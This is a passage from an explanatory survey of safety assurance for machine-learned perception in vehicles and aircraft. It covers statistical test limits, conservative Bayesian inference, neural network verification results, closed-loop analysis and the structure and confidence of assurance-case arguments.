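Dong and colleagues also applied the method to object detectors for a simulated underwater vehicle and a real wheeled robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. Training on disturbed images improved the underwater vehicle's estimated reliability. The same kind of training lowered the robot's mean average precision on test images from 0.99 to 0.80, and Dong and colleagues warn that trading accuracy for robustness in this way can make a network less reliable overall.

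The method covers only classification. Dong and colleagues leave an object's position, the timing of its detection and its tracking to later work, and all of these matter for braking. They also treat successive inputs as independent, which is unrealistic for video. They accept that assuming the cell estimates are independent is also hard to justify in practice, but doubt that any equally rigorous method relies on weaker assumptions.

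### Adding wrong labels and foreign roads to the sum

Some of the conditions behind a clean test can enter the calculation as numbers. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) shows how, using an invented component that recognises stop signs in Germany. The component may miss a sign without giving a warning in at most 0.2% of cases, and testing must show this with 99.99% confidence. On 100,000 perfectly labelled images of stop signs, the component passes if it misses fewer than 149.

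They then allow for use outside the intended domain, for instance when a driver crosses into France. Nobody can test every situation outside the domain, so they assume the worst, that the component always fails there. If *q* is the probability of such use:

probability of an unsafe miss ≤ (miss rate inside the domain) × (1 − q) + q

In the example, setting *q* at 0.05% lowers the miss rate allowed in the test to 0.15%. Two safeguards offset part of this reduction. One detects probable errors while the car is driving. It catches 85 of 200 misses, which supports a claim, at the required confidence, that it catches at least 30% of misses. The other uses satellite positioning to detect when the car has left Germany.

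Wrong labels also count against the component. If 0.1% of labels are wrong, Kläs and colleagues assume that every wrong label hides a miss, and subtract 0.1 percentage points from the failure rate the test is allowed to show.

| What the calculation includes | Highest miss rate allowed with perfect labels | With 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Test results only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Use outside the domain | 0.15% | 0.05% |
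| Detection of probable errors | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Detection of use outside Germany | 0.25% | 0.15% |

Each row includes the conditions in the rows above it. In the simplest case, wrong labels reduce the permitted number of misses from 148 to 63.

The scheme makes an assessor's job easier, because anyone who doubts the 0.05% can substitute another number. But Kläs and colleagues say that statistics alone usually can't supply this figure, so it has to come partly from expert judgement. They also advise against taking numerical credit for advanced software that recognises unfamiliar inputs, because nobody has a representative sample of inputs from outside the domain to test it on. They name correlation between test images as another threat but don't quantify it.

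The calculation also shows why this kind of evidence cannot support a target of one in ten million. Wrong labels and undetected use outside the domain add to the limit, however many tests the component passes. A label error rate of 0.1% is 10,000 times the target. The team would have to show that fewer than one label in ten million could hide a miss, which is as difficult as the original problem.

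### Starting from what the team already believes

The 3 ÷ n limit assumes that nothing was known about the detector before the test. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, says it is more realistic to ask what driving can add to the claims a developer could already make, since nobody would develop a vehicle without taking precautions that give some confidence in it.

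Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine earlier beliefs with new results. An assessor gives each possible miss rate a probability before the test, called the prior, then raises or lowers it according to how well that miss rate predicts the results. But few people could justify a probability for every possible miss rate, and when failures are rare, the choice of prior can largely determine the answer.

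Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. The assessor commits to one or two statements, such as "I am 90% confident that the miss rate is at most one in 100 million", and calculates with the least favourable prior that agrees with them. Let θ be the confidence before testing that the miss rate is at most ε, and let *b* be the higher rate that the team wants to claim. After *n* encounters without a miss, the confidence that the rate is at most *b* is at least:

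θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

In the least favourable prior, a good detector has a miss rate of exactly ε and a bad one has a rate just above *b*. With these rates, a clean run is the weakest possible evidence that a detector is good, and the test is as unlikely as possible to expose a bad one.

For a claim of one in ten million, with ε at one in 100 million, the number of clean encounters needed for 95% confidence is:

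| Confidence before testing that the miss rate is at most one in 100 million | Clean encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33 million |
| 90% | 8.3 million |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs only about a quarter of the original 30 million. One who starts with 95% needs no test, because the prior already meets the target. The reduction in testing therefore depends on the evidence for the starting figure. Records of careful data collection and training, such as those AMLAS requires, justify some confidence in a detector, but no established method converts them into 90% confidence in a failure rate of one in 100 million.

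Experience is another reason to be cautious about high starting figures. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, says that expensive analyses supporting claims that accidents are very improbable "are so often wrong".

A single miss can also leave no guaranteed confidence in the claim. The statement that the failure rate is at most ε allows for a detector that never fails, and the least favourable prior puts all the initial confidence in that possibility, which one miss rules out. To avoid this, the assessor must also state a lower limit below which the failure rate certainly does not fall.

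### The rates that component testing can support

Suppose a team tests a component on 100,000 independent encounters and finds no misses. If sampling error is the only uncertainty, the upper limit on the miss rate is about one in 33,000. If 0.1% of the labels might also hide a miss, the limit rises to about one in 1,000. Adding another 0.05% for undetected use outside the domain raises it to about one in 650.

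Tests of a detector alone can therefore plausibly support a miss rate between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 encounters. A maker with 300,000 varied encounters might have a large enough sample to support one in 100,000, but its rates of label error and use outside the domain would also have to be well below that. Littlewood similarly argues in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

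Whether such a rate is enough depends on how often a miss would lead to a collision. If a car has to brake for a pedestrian once every 1,000 miles, it does so 100,000 times in 100 million miles. At one miss in 10,000, the detector would overlook ten pedestrians. Some would get out of the way and others would survive being hit, but human drivers are involved in only about one death of any kind over the same distance. A manufacturer that wants to match human drivers needs either evidence beyond the detector's test results or another system in the car that catches most of the detector's misses.

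## The view that properties of a trained network can be proved

Tests of a detector alone can support a miss rate of perhaps one in 10,000 encounters. Researchers in formal verification hope to get past that limit with proofs. Once a team freezes the parameters, a neural network is a fixed mathematical function that multiplies, adds and compares numbers in a known order. Some statements about such a function can be proved, just as we can prove that x² is never negative. A proof covers every input in the stated range, including those nobody has tried. These proofs are about the network itself, and logicians separately try to check the safety argument around it.

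### Local robustness

The property that researchers prove most often is local robustness, which means that a network's output does not change when a given input changes by less than a stated amount. Let class(x) be the class to which a network gives its highest score for image *x*. The network is locally robust at an image x₀, with tolerance ε, if:

class(x) = class(x₀) for every x in which no pixel value differs from x₀ by more than ε

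For a detector, the condition might be that at least one box still marks the same object.

Cameras usually record each colour of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, which developers rescale to run from 0 to 1. A tolerance of 1/255 therefore lets every value move one step up or down, a change that people can hardly see. A picture of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values. If each can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are 3^3,072 possible pictures, a number with 1,466 digits. A single proof can cover all of these pictures, which are too many to test one by one.

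### Bounding and case splitting

Most networks consist of artificial neurons that add up weighted inputs and pass the sum through a simple function. The most common one is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show how a proof works:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose the requirement is that *y* never exceeds 1.5 while *x* is between −1 and 1. A verifier, a program that searches for a proof, could begin with interval bounds, which track the lowest and highest possible values through the network. Both *x* and −*x* lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, and *y* lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement, because it includes the case where both neurons output 1, which would require *x* to be 1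 and −1 at the same time.

The verifier can then split the problem by the sign of *x*:

- If *x* is zero or more, the second neuron gives 0, so y = x, which is at most 1.
- If *x* is negative, the first neuron gives 0, so y = −x, which is also at most 1.

The two cases cover the whole range, so *y* is at most 1 and the requirement holds for infinitely many inputs.

Modern verifiers can often avoid a split by using sloping lines as bounds. On this range, ReLU(x) is never above (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds the two bounds, *x* cancels out, so *y* is at most 1. In a deep network, though, the gaps between the lines and the true values build up from layer to layer, so the verifier still has to split.

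Splitting takes a lot of computation because each neuron has two cases, so *n* neurons can have 2ⁿ combinations. For 300 neurons, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) attributes the difficulty to these either-or conditions, since the rest of a network consists of linear equations that standard methods solve easily. Many combinations are impossible, such as both neurons in the example being positive, and a good verifier discards these many at a time.

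A neuron also needs no split if its input stays on one side of zero throughout the range. With a small tolerance, this may be true of most neurons. A larger tolerance leaves more neurons to split, which is one reason proofs about images tend to cover only slight changes.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

The landmark in this field is a set of proofs about an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The prototype used 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved several requirements on them when existing dedicated tools could handle only a single layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

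Their algorithm looks for a counterexample, an input in the permitted range whose output breaks the requirement. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear conditions. For each neuron, it keeps one value from before the ReLU and one from after it, and at first it doesn't require the two to match the ReLU function. It then corrects mismatches and out-of-range values one at a time, and considers a ReLU's two cases separately only where these corrections are not enough. If it exhausts every case without finding a counterexample, the requirement is proved.

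Katz and colleagues also showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm always solves it quickly. Their algorithm therefore still takes exponential time in the worst case, but in practice it could ignore many of the neurons.

The requirements were ones an aviation engineer could write. The network must always advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never if it is close and on a collision course.

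### What verifiers could solve in 2025

Since 2020, researchers have compared their tools each year at VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool solves it by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. These are results for the 2025 winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines sloping-line bounds with case splitting, as reported by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*:

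| Task of the network | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexamples | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 17 | 1 | 100% |
| Small pictures in 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 137 | 38 | 87.5% |
| Small pictures in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 100 | 29 | 64.5% |
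| Small pictures, using vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 62.5% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 43 | 95.6% |

The collision-avoidance problems originally took from seconds to days to solve, and some runs never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all of them within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The 47 counterexamples are as useful as the proofs, because each is a situation where a network breaks a written requirement.

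The table also shows that a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the tool solved every VGG16 problem. Some of these problems allowed only a single pixel to change, while others allowed changes to all 150,528 input values.

For the two sets of small pictures and the transformers, the organisers of those problems left out images that a basic verifier could already handle, so the shares solved are not shares of ordinary images. For the transformers they also removed most images with a known counterexample, so the zero in that row is weak evidence of how robust the networks are. On the traffic-sign problems, the tool found a counterexample in almost every case and proved robustness in none, but these problems used only nine images, with five tolerances each.

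A verifier is software and can be wrong. In one set of 50 problems, every problem had a hidden counterexample. α,β-CROWN found all 50, but two other tools wrongly reported 12 and 18 of the properties as proved. On CIFAR-100, a tool named NNV reported proofs of 190 out of 200 properties, but α,β-CROWN had found counterexamples to 29 of the same 200, so the two tools' results must conflict on at least 19. NNV includes a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain some of the errors.

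The main scoring nevertheless counted none of these as NNV's mistakes and ranked it first on CIFAR-100. A second scoring, which accepted a counterexample if it came within a millionth of breaking the property, counted 19 mistakes and ranked NNV last. Kaulen and colleagues introduced the second scoring after finding that an input could break a property on one computer but not on another, because the two round numbers differently. An engineer who uses such a proof in a safety case has to show that it holds for the arithmetic of the chip in the car, or that it leaves a margin larger than any rounding error. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, invited entries for a seventh competition in July 2026.

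### From pixels to people

A safety case for a pedestrian detector needs a claim close to this one:

for every image x in P, the detector reports a pedestrian

Here *P* is the set of all images, within the operational design domain, that show a pedestrian for whom the car may have to brake. A verifier can check this claim only if someone describes *P* as conditions on pixel values, which nobody can do. Researchers therefore replace *P* with small regions around images that people have labelled.

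Suppose a team photographs a woman in a dark coat at the kerb and proves that the detector finds her in every image where each pixel is within one brightness level of the photograph. The proof covers an enormous number of images, and a safety case could use it to rule out faint camera noise as the cause of a miss in that scene. But when she takes a step forward, some pixels change from dark coat to pale road, perhaps by 100 brightness levels, and the proof no longer applies.

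A wider tolerance would not solve this, even with unlimited computing power. If every pixel may change by 100 steps, the region includes the image after her next stride, but it also includes images in which road has replaced her whole coat and no woman is visible. The detector would be right to report nothing in those images, so the requirement would be wrong.

A network can also be locally robust when its original answer is wrong. If the detector misses the woman in the photograph, a verifier may be able to prove that it misses her in every nearby image too.

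One set of problems in the 2025 competition used a cut-down version of YOLOv2, an ancestor of the object detector in SMIRK. The property to be proved was that at least one box would still predict the same object with enough confidence after any bounded change to a given image. α,β-CROWN proved this for 61 of 72 images. The property allows any number of false alarms. The images were also only 52 pixels square. If they came from a camera with a 60-degree horizontal field of view, each pixel would span about 1.1 metres at a distance of 50 metres, and an adult would be less than two pixels tall.

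Some researchers state the permitted change in physical terms. In the MetaRoom problems, the camera moves or turns slightly, and the network must still recognise the object in view. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of 100 such problems, but the movements were tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 60 km/h covers in less than a millionth of a second.

Another approach puts a second network, a generator, in front of the first. The generator draws a road scene from the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings. The verifier treats the two networks as one, so the input is these five numbers instead of thousands of pixels. Engineers can then write a requirement such as "the estimated distance stays close to the true one". In the competition's version, three tools solved all 21 problems, with nine proofs and 12 counterexamples. This comes closer to what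 a safety case needs, but the proof covers only scenes that the generator can draw, which might not include, for example, a person pushing a bicycle. The team would also have to show by testing that the generator's pictures represent real roads.

The collision-avoidance networks do not have this problem because their five inputs are physical quantities, such as the speeds and courses of the two aircraft. "The other aircraft is far away" is a condition on numbers that the network receives, so a proof can cover every such situation, not just those close to a few recorded examples. Someone still has to show that the sensors measure those quantities accurately and that following the advice prevents collisions. The same would be true of a network that calculated time to collision from distance and speed, or of a simple safeguard that used such numbers. The obstacle is therefore the use of a camera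 image to decide what is in the world, rather than learning itself.

### Closed-loop analysis of a taxiing aircraft

Engineers who cannot prove that a vision network is correct can still analyse how its errors would affect the vehicle. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A network named TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle at which it is pointing, and a controller steers using these estimates. The aircraft must never be more than 8 metres from the line or more than 35 degrees off course.

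They removed the camera and the network from the analysis and put a table of probabilities in their place. To build it, they divided the positions into five zones and the headings into three, and counted how often TaxiNet was right on 11,108 labelled images. This is the table for headings:

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
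| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

A program called a probabilistic model checker then checks every possible sequence of estimates, steering commands and movements, and adds up the probabilities of those that break a limit. The first two moves can be worked out by hand from the probabilities and rules that Păsăreanu and colleagues published. The aircraft starts on the line, pointing straight ahead.

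1. With a probability of 26.6%, the controller turns right, nearly always because TaxiNet estimates that the aircraft is pointing left. The aircraft is now right of the line and pointing right.
2. With a probability of 3.7%, the controller turns right again, usually because TaxiNet places the aircraft on the line and pointing left. In the model, this second turn takes it past 35 degrees.

The probability of both is 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%. The model of the aircraft's movement is very coarse, so this figure is not an estimate for Boeing's aircraft. But a wrong estimate is harmless if the next one corrects it, and the analysis, unlike a table of accuracy, finds which combinations of estimates are harmful.

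The multiplication is valid only if errors at the second move are independent of those at the first, given the aircraft's true position and heading. But a patch of glare could make TaxiNet estimate "left" in both images. If a "left" estimate always persisted in this way, the probability of passing 35 degrees after two moves would rise to about 9%. Errors cluster in the same way in a pedestrian detector, which makes single images a poor unit for testing it.

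Păsăreanu and colleagues state two further assumptions, that the images are a representative, independent sample and that there is no distribution shift. They also tried to account for uncertainty in the probabilities by calculating confidence intervals. With the intervals, the program could handle only three moves within two hours, whereas the analysis without them took less than a tenth of a second for 29 moves. The intervals also left out any error that never appeared in the data. TaxiNet never estimated "right" in the 2,101 images where the aircraft was pointing left, but the true rate of that error could still be as high as 0.14%.

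They then added a check that uses the values of certain neurons to predict when TaxiNet is likely to be wrong. About 82% of the images passed, and on those the accuracy for headings rose from 70% to 76%. When an image fails, the system takes another, and after a set number of failures in a row it stops. The calculated probability of stopping was very small, but here too the model assumes that each new image is independent. With a limit of ten failures, that assumption gives a probability of about one in 30 million for ten in a row, but low sun could make all ten images fail together.

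Later work relaxes one of these assumptions. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) divides the TaxiNet images into bright and dark and builds a separate table for each. Engineers can then analyse 20 time steps in the dark, or a change from light to dark, without relying on an average over both. They still have to list the conditions that matter and collect enough images of each.

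*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) takes the opposite approach, using a photorealistic simulator to search for sequences of images that make the whole system fail. Such a search can reveal a dangerous combination that would not show up in a table of averages, but finding no failures does not prove that none exist.

A car maker could apply the TaxiNet method to braking, using a table of how often the detector misses people at each distance and in each kind of light. The result would be a conditional claim that if the detector's error rates match the table, the car hits pedestrians no more often than a calculated limit. The calculation can be exact, but the error rates come from testing and are subject to its limits on sample size, labels and operational profile.

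### Settling for a statistical guarantee

Several researchers who work on verification doubt that it can provide the assurance a safety case needs. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, conclude that existing methods cannot provide it, and that guaranteeing no failures at all is infeasible in practice. Their main reasons are the uncertainty of the environment, the size of modern networks, and the lack of methods that are both rigorous and efficient. They also doubt that a network can be "possibly perfect", as a small, carefully built program might be, because failures in networks are so easy to find.

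The argument that networks are too large to verify has since weakened. Bensalem and colleagues put the limit for methods that calculate bounds at about 10,000 neurons, and considered verification a poor option for the large models that industry uses. The 2025 competition included proofs about VGG16, a far larger network, though they covered only limited changes to a few images. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the Reluplex approach to convolutional networks, which many image detectors use. Faster tools can prove more properties about pixels, but they do not help specify which images contain a pedestrian.

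Bensalem and colleagues discuss attempts to get round that problem with formal languages. In one, engineers can use an expression such as *pedestrian(x)* to mean that *x* really is a pedestrian, and write rules about how the car should respond. This lets them reason precisely about the rest of the system, but the expression only gives the missing definition a name. The network may be wrong about *x*, so Bensalem and colleagues want each such expression to carry an error rate and a level of confidence:

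P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

In words, the error rate is at most ε, with confidence greater than 1 − δ. They do not expect a network to achieve this alone, and propose running it with a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks each decision. During development, the team records the network's internal values for many labelled inputs, groups similar ones, and draws a box around each group. Some boxes contain mostly good decisions and others mostly bad ones. In use, the monitor accepts a decision that falls in a good box, rejects one that falls in a bad box, and gives a warning about any that falls outside the boxes.

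The guarantee limits both the error rate inside each box and how often a future input falls outside the boxes the team has confirmed. Bensalem and colleagues leave the formula that combines these limits to future work. They also point out that a monitor could make any network safe by rejecting everything, which would make the system useless. For a car, each unnecessary rejection might mean braking when nobody is there or handing control to a driver who is not ready.

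The guarantee for a box depends on how many labelled examples it contains. One method they suggest is Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for how far an observed average can be from the true one. With *m* independent examples and no errors among them, it gives a 95% upper limit on the error rate of:

√(ln 20 ÷ 2m)

For 10,000 examples, the limit is about 1.2%. The 3 ÷ n rule, which is designed for runs with no failures, gives 0.03% from the same data. Even this lower figure requires 10,000 independent, correctly labelled examples in a single box.

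## What formal logic and confidence figures add to a safety argument

Test results, proofs about a network and records of its development are evidence, but somebody still has to argue that together they show the car is safe. Logic can show whether that conclusion follows from the premises, and a computer can check this if engineers write the argument in a formal language. Somebody still has to examine the roads, the labels and the cameras to find out whether any premise is false.

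### Deductive and inductive steps

A step in an argument is deductive if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. It is inductive if the premises support the conclusion but could be true while the conclusion is false. A short argument about a detector contains both kinds:

| Statement | How it is reached |
|---|---|
| The detector missed nobody in 3,000 test encounters. | Evidence |
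| If its miss rate were one in 1,000 or more, a clean run would have a probability of at most 5%. | Deductive, if the encounters are independent |
| Its miss rate in the test conditions is below one in 1,000. | Inductive |
| Its miss rate on the road is below one in 1,000. | Inductive |
| The car has to brake for at most 1,000 pedestrians a year. | Premise |
| The expected number of misses is below one a year. | Deductive |

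Engineers can make an inductive step deductive by adding a premise. For example, to infer performance on the road from test results, they could add "the miss rate on the road is no higher than in the test". The step is then logically valid, so any doubt about it becomes doubt about the new premise. Adding the premise doesn't tell the engineers anything new about the road, but it lets a reviewer see exactly which claim needs evidence.

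### A box that covers the whole pedestrian

In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) checked one small argument about a pedestrian detector by machine. A predicted box can have a high intersection over union with the labelled box and still be dangerous. A box that leaves out a person's arm and shoulder can score above 0.5, but if the car's planning software treats everything outside the box as free space, the car may hit the arm. A box much larger than the person may score below 0.5, even though a car that stays out of it can't touch them. Cheng and colleagues therefore call a detection safe if the predicted box strictly contains the labelled box.

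Trained detectors often break this rule. Rather than retrain the network, Cheng and colleagues add a post-processor, a short program that alters the network's output:

1. For every predicted box on the training images that fails to cover its label, measure how far it would have to stretch to do so.
2. Keep the largest stretch in each direction. In their example, three boxes need their widths multiplied by 1.9, 1.8 and 1.0, and their heights by 1.0, 1.2 and 1.0, so the program keeps 1.9 and 1.2.
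3. In use, stretch every box the network draws by those two factors.

The stretched box has 2.28 times the area of the original. If the original fitted perfectly, the new one has an intersection over union of 1 ÷ 2.28, or 0.44, and would count as a false alarm under the test that SMIRK's developers used. The car also has to keep clear of a lot of empty road, so it may brake for people it could have passed safely. Stretching also doesn't help when the network draws no box around a pedestrian.

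### The premises missing from the proof

Cheng and colleagues first drew their argument in GSN, with two premises, E1 and E2, under the goal G1. They then translated it into formulas for PVS, an interactive theorem prover, in which a person proposes the steps of a proof and the program checks them. The goal did not follow. They had to add two more premises, E3 and E4:

| Label | Statement |
|---|---|
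| E1 | The training data are a faithful approximation of the operational design domain. |
| E2 | On the training data, the stretched box always covers the label. |
| E3 | On the training data, the label always covers the pedestrian. |
| E4 | If A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C. |
| G1 | Throughout the operational design domain, the stretched box covers the pedestrian. |

With all four, the proof is short. On any training image, the stretched box covers the label, which covers the person, so the stretched box covers the person. E1 then extends this from the training images to the whole domain, and PVS accepted the result.

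No assessor would question E4, which is a fact of geometry, but E3 is a claim about the work of the people who drew the boxes and may well be false. Someone who accepted the original drawing would have no reason to ask for evidence about the labels. The translation made this gap impossible to overlook, though a careful reader might have spotted it without a theorem prover.

The remaining weakness is in E1, and PVS could not detect it because a theorem prover assumes its premises are true. Cheng and colleagues formalized "faithful approximation" as a condition on any possible relation between an image and the detector's output: if the relation holds throughout the training set, it must hold throughout the domain. One such relation holds only for images in the training set, so E1 requires every image in the domain to be a training image. No real data set can satisfy that, so the proof is valid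 but its conclusion is unsupported for any real car. Cheng and colleagues call the condition "extremely strong", say they chose it to keep the example easy to follow, and plan to replace it with claims that engineers can measure.

The exercise also matters for attempts to calculate confidence. Many of these use Dempster-Shafer theory, in which an assessor divides belief in a claim between "true", "false" and "undecided", then applies rules to combine the beliefs from several pieces of evidence. An assessor who is 100% confident in E1 and E2 could apply such a rule to the original drawing and get 100% confidence in G1. But G1 does not follow without E3, and the rule does not account for a premise that nobody wrote down. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the calculated figure is only an upper bound until someone has shown that the premises imply the goal.

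### Assurance 2.0

Few safety cases are simple enough to translate into formulas. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) ask for much of the same discipline in ordinary language, with every step deductive if at all possible. Where the subclaims don't establish the main claim by themselves, the engineer adds a side claim stating the condition under which they would. For example, an argument that goes hazard by hazard needs the side claim that the list of hazards is complete, which needs its own evidence.

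Sometimes nobody can write a side claim that the evidence would support. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that software for drawing safety cases should then insert an empty claim, labelled "something missing here", which stays on the diagram as a reminder. They accept inductive steps in a finished case only where strictly necessary, and want the gap acknowledged. For a pedestrian detector, the step from test images to the road will probably always have to be inductive, with its gap acknowledged.

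They are also strict about what counts as evidence. It must do more than agree with a claim, since weak evidence may agree equally well with the opposite. One measure they recommend compares how probable the evidence *e* would be if the claim *c* were true and if it were false:

weight = [P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] ÷ [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

Suppose the claim is that a detector finds wheelchair users as reliably as people on foot, and the evidence is that it passed a general test in which one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair. The detector might have a 90% chance of passing if the claim is true and an 88% chance if it is false, because so few of the images show wheelchair users. The weight of this evidence is 0.02 ÷ 1.78, or about 0.01. Passing a test on 500 wheelchair users, with chances of 90% and 10%, would have a weight of 0.8. In most cases Bloomfield and Rushby would accept an informal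 judgement of low, medium or high, which is enough to show that the general test is almost worthless for this claim.

The same question can improve the wording of a claim. In their example, a team reports that a system "passed N tests". Almost any system eventually passes N tests if nobody counts the failures. The team therefore has to claim that the system handled N demands in a row without failure and that no other failures occurred. The 3 ÷ n limit on a failure rate depends on both conditions.

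### Doubts that would defeat the argument

The third part of Assurance 2.0 is a search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds. Applied to the claim that a detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000, they might be:

- Rebutting, a reason to think the claim false: in a trial in heavy rain, the detector missed one person in 50.
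- Undermining, a reason to distrust the evidence: the labellers overlooked the same people in dark coats that the detector did.
- Undercutting, a reason why the conclusion would not follow even from sound evidence: all the test images came from one city.

Bloomfield and Rushby compare defeaters to hazards, which engineers search for systematically and record in a log. The team must defeat each one by showing that it is mistaken or by changing the system or the argument, or else accept it as a residual doubt if the risk is small enough. A case is "indefeasible" when no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to the most capable general-purpose AI systems, states that while a defeater is unresolved, the claim it affects and every claim above it, including the top-level claim, count as unsupported.

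Safety engineers at the consultancy Adelard (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) turned these ideas into templates for autonomous systems with learned components. They wrote the templates for Dstl, the British defence research laboratory, and reviewed them with outside experts in two workshops on defeaters. The templates cover requirements, hazard analysis, a learned sensor, safety monitors and later changes to the system. They list general sources of doubt, including hazards missing from the case, personal bias and tests with too little coverage. Once the team has answered a doubt, the doubt becomes a claim with its own evidence. For example, "the tests did not cover enough kinds of pedestrian" might become "the tests covered every kind on the following list".

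For a learned pedestrian detector, Burton sorts the doubts by the part of the argument they attack:

| Part of the argument | Doubt | What might reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | People may not agree on what a pedestrian is, or on where and how pedestrians may appear. | A narrower domain, or a requirement to detect every obstacle, human or not |
| Inference | The causes of failure are entangled inside the network, so the argument may not address all of them. | Safety analysis backed by targeted experiments |
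| Evidence | The test images may not represent the road, or the team may have misread the results. | Statistical analysis and several different kinds of test |

Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, also warn that a network may have come to depend on traces left in its training images by particular lenses, filters and buffers. If so, the detector would perform worse in a car with different hardware, even with the same parameters.

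Burton and colleagues also looked for a defeater by experiment. They trained a network on street photographs, hid the lower half of every pedestrian it had detected in 383 test images, and compared the network's internal activity with and without the masking. They picked out ten internal channels that responded mainly to the lower body. These were active for 80% to 85% of the unmasked pedestrians and at most 25% of the masked ones. Counting misses on an ordinary test set would not have revealed this dependence. The result is a reason to test the detector on people whose legs are hidden, for example behind a pushchair or a parked car. It does not show that the detector misses them, and the network still detects the woman in the one masked image they print.

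### Ten claims at 95%

Burton and colleagues express the link between test results and safety as a quantitative conditional: if a measurement on a sample of images exceeds a stated target, then the probability that the detector meets its safety guarantee exceeds the required level. An assessor can accept the measurement and still reject the conditional. To defend it, a team has to show that the sample could expose dangerous faults, that it represents the domain, that the measurement tracks safety, and that the result extends to failures with unknown causes.

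Each of these claims is open to some doubt, and small doubts add up. Suppose a safety argument needs ten claims to be true, and an assessor is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If the assessor knows nothing about how they depend on one another, the only guarantee is:

1 − (10 × 0.05) = 0.50

This lower figure is the worst case, in which the ten 5% doubts never overlap, so there is a 50% chance that exactly one claim is false. If the claims are instead either all true or all false, the probability that they are all true is 0.95. To guarantee 95% confidence in the conclusion whatever the dependence between claims, the assessor would need 99.5% confidence in each one. These figures apply only if the conclusion follows deductively from the ten claims. If the argument also needs an unstated eleventh premise, as the argument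 about boxes did, even 0.50 is not guaranteed.

Bloomfield (2024) gives a formula for what such doubt does to a failure rate:

expected rate = target × confidence + worst rate × (1 − confidence)

Suppose a detector has a claimed miss rate of one in 10,000, and the true rate is at most one in 100 if that claim is wrong. With 95% confidence in the claim, the expected miss rate could be as high as about one in 1,700. With the 60% confidence from the ten claims, it could be as high as about one in 250. Even at 95% confidence, the 5% chance that the claim is wrong could add more than five times as much to the expected rate as the claimed rate does. A team in this position would gain more from checking its labels and test roads than from improving the detector's score. Bloomfield warns against letting such a calculation turn into bargaining over a single number.

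### Counterexamples to the calculations

Researchers have proposed many other, more elaborate ways to calculate confidence. Graydon and Holloway (2016), two NASA engineers, examined 12 of them in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They reproduced each technique's published example where they could, then changed it slightly to see whether the answer stayed plausible. They found counterexamples to nine of the techniques. For the other three, they found no example they could adapt fairly.

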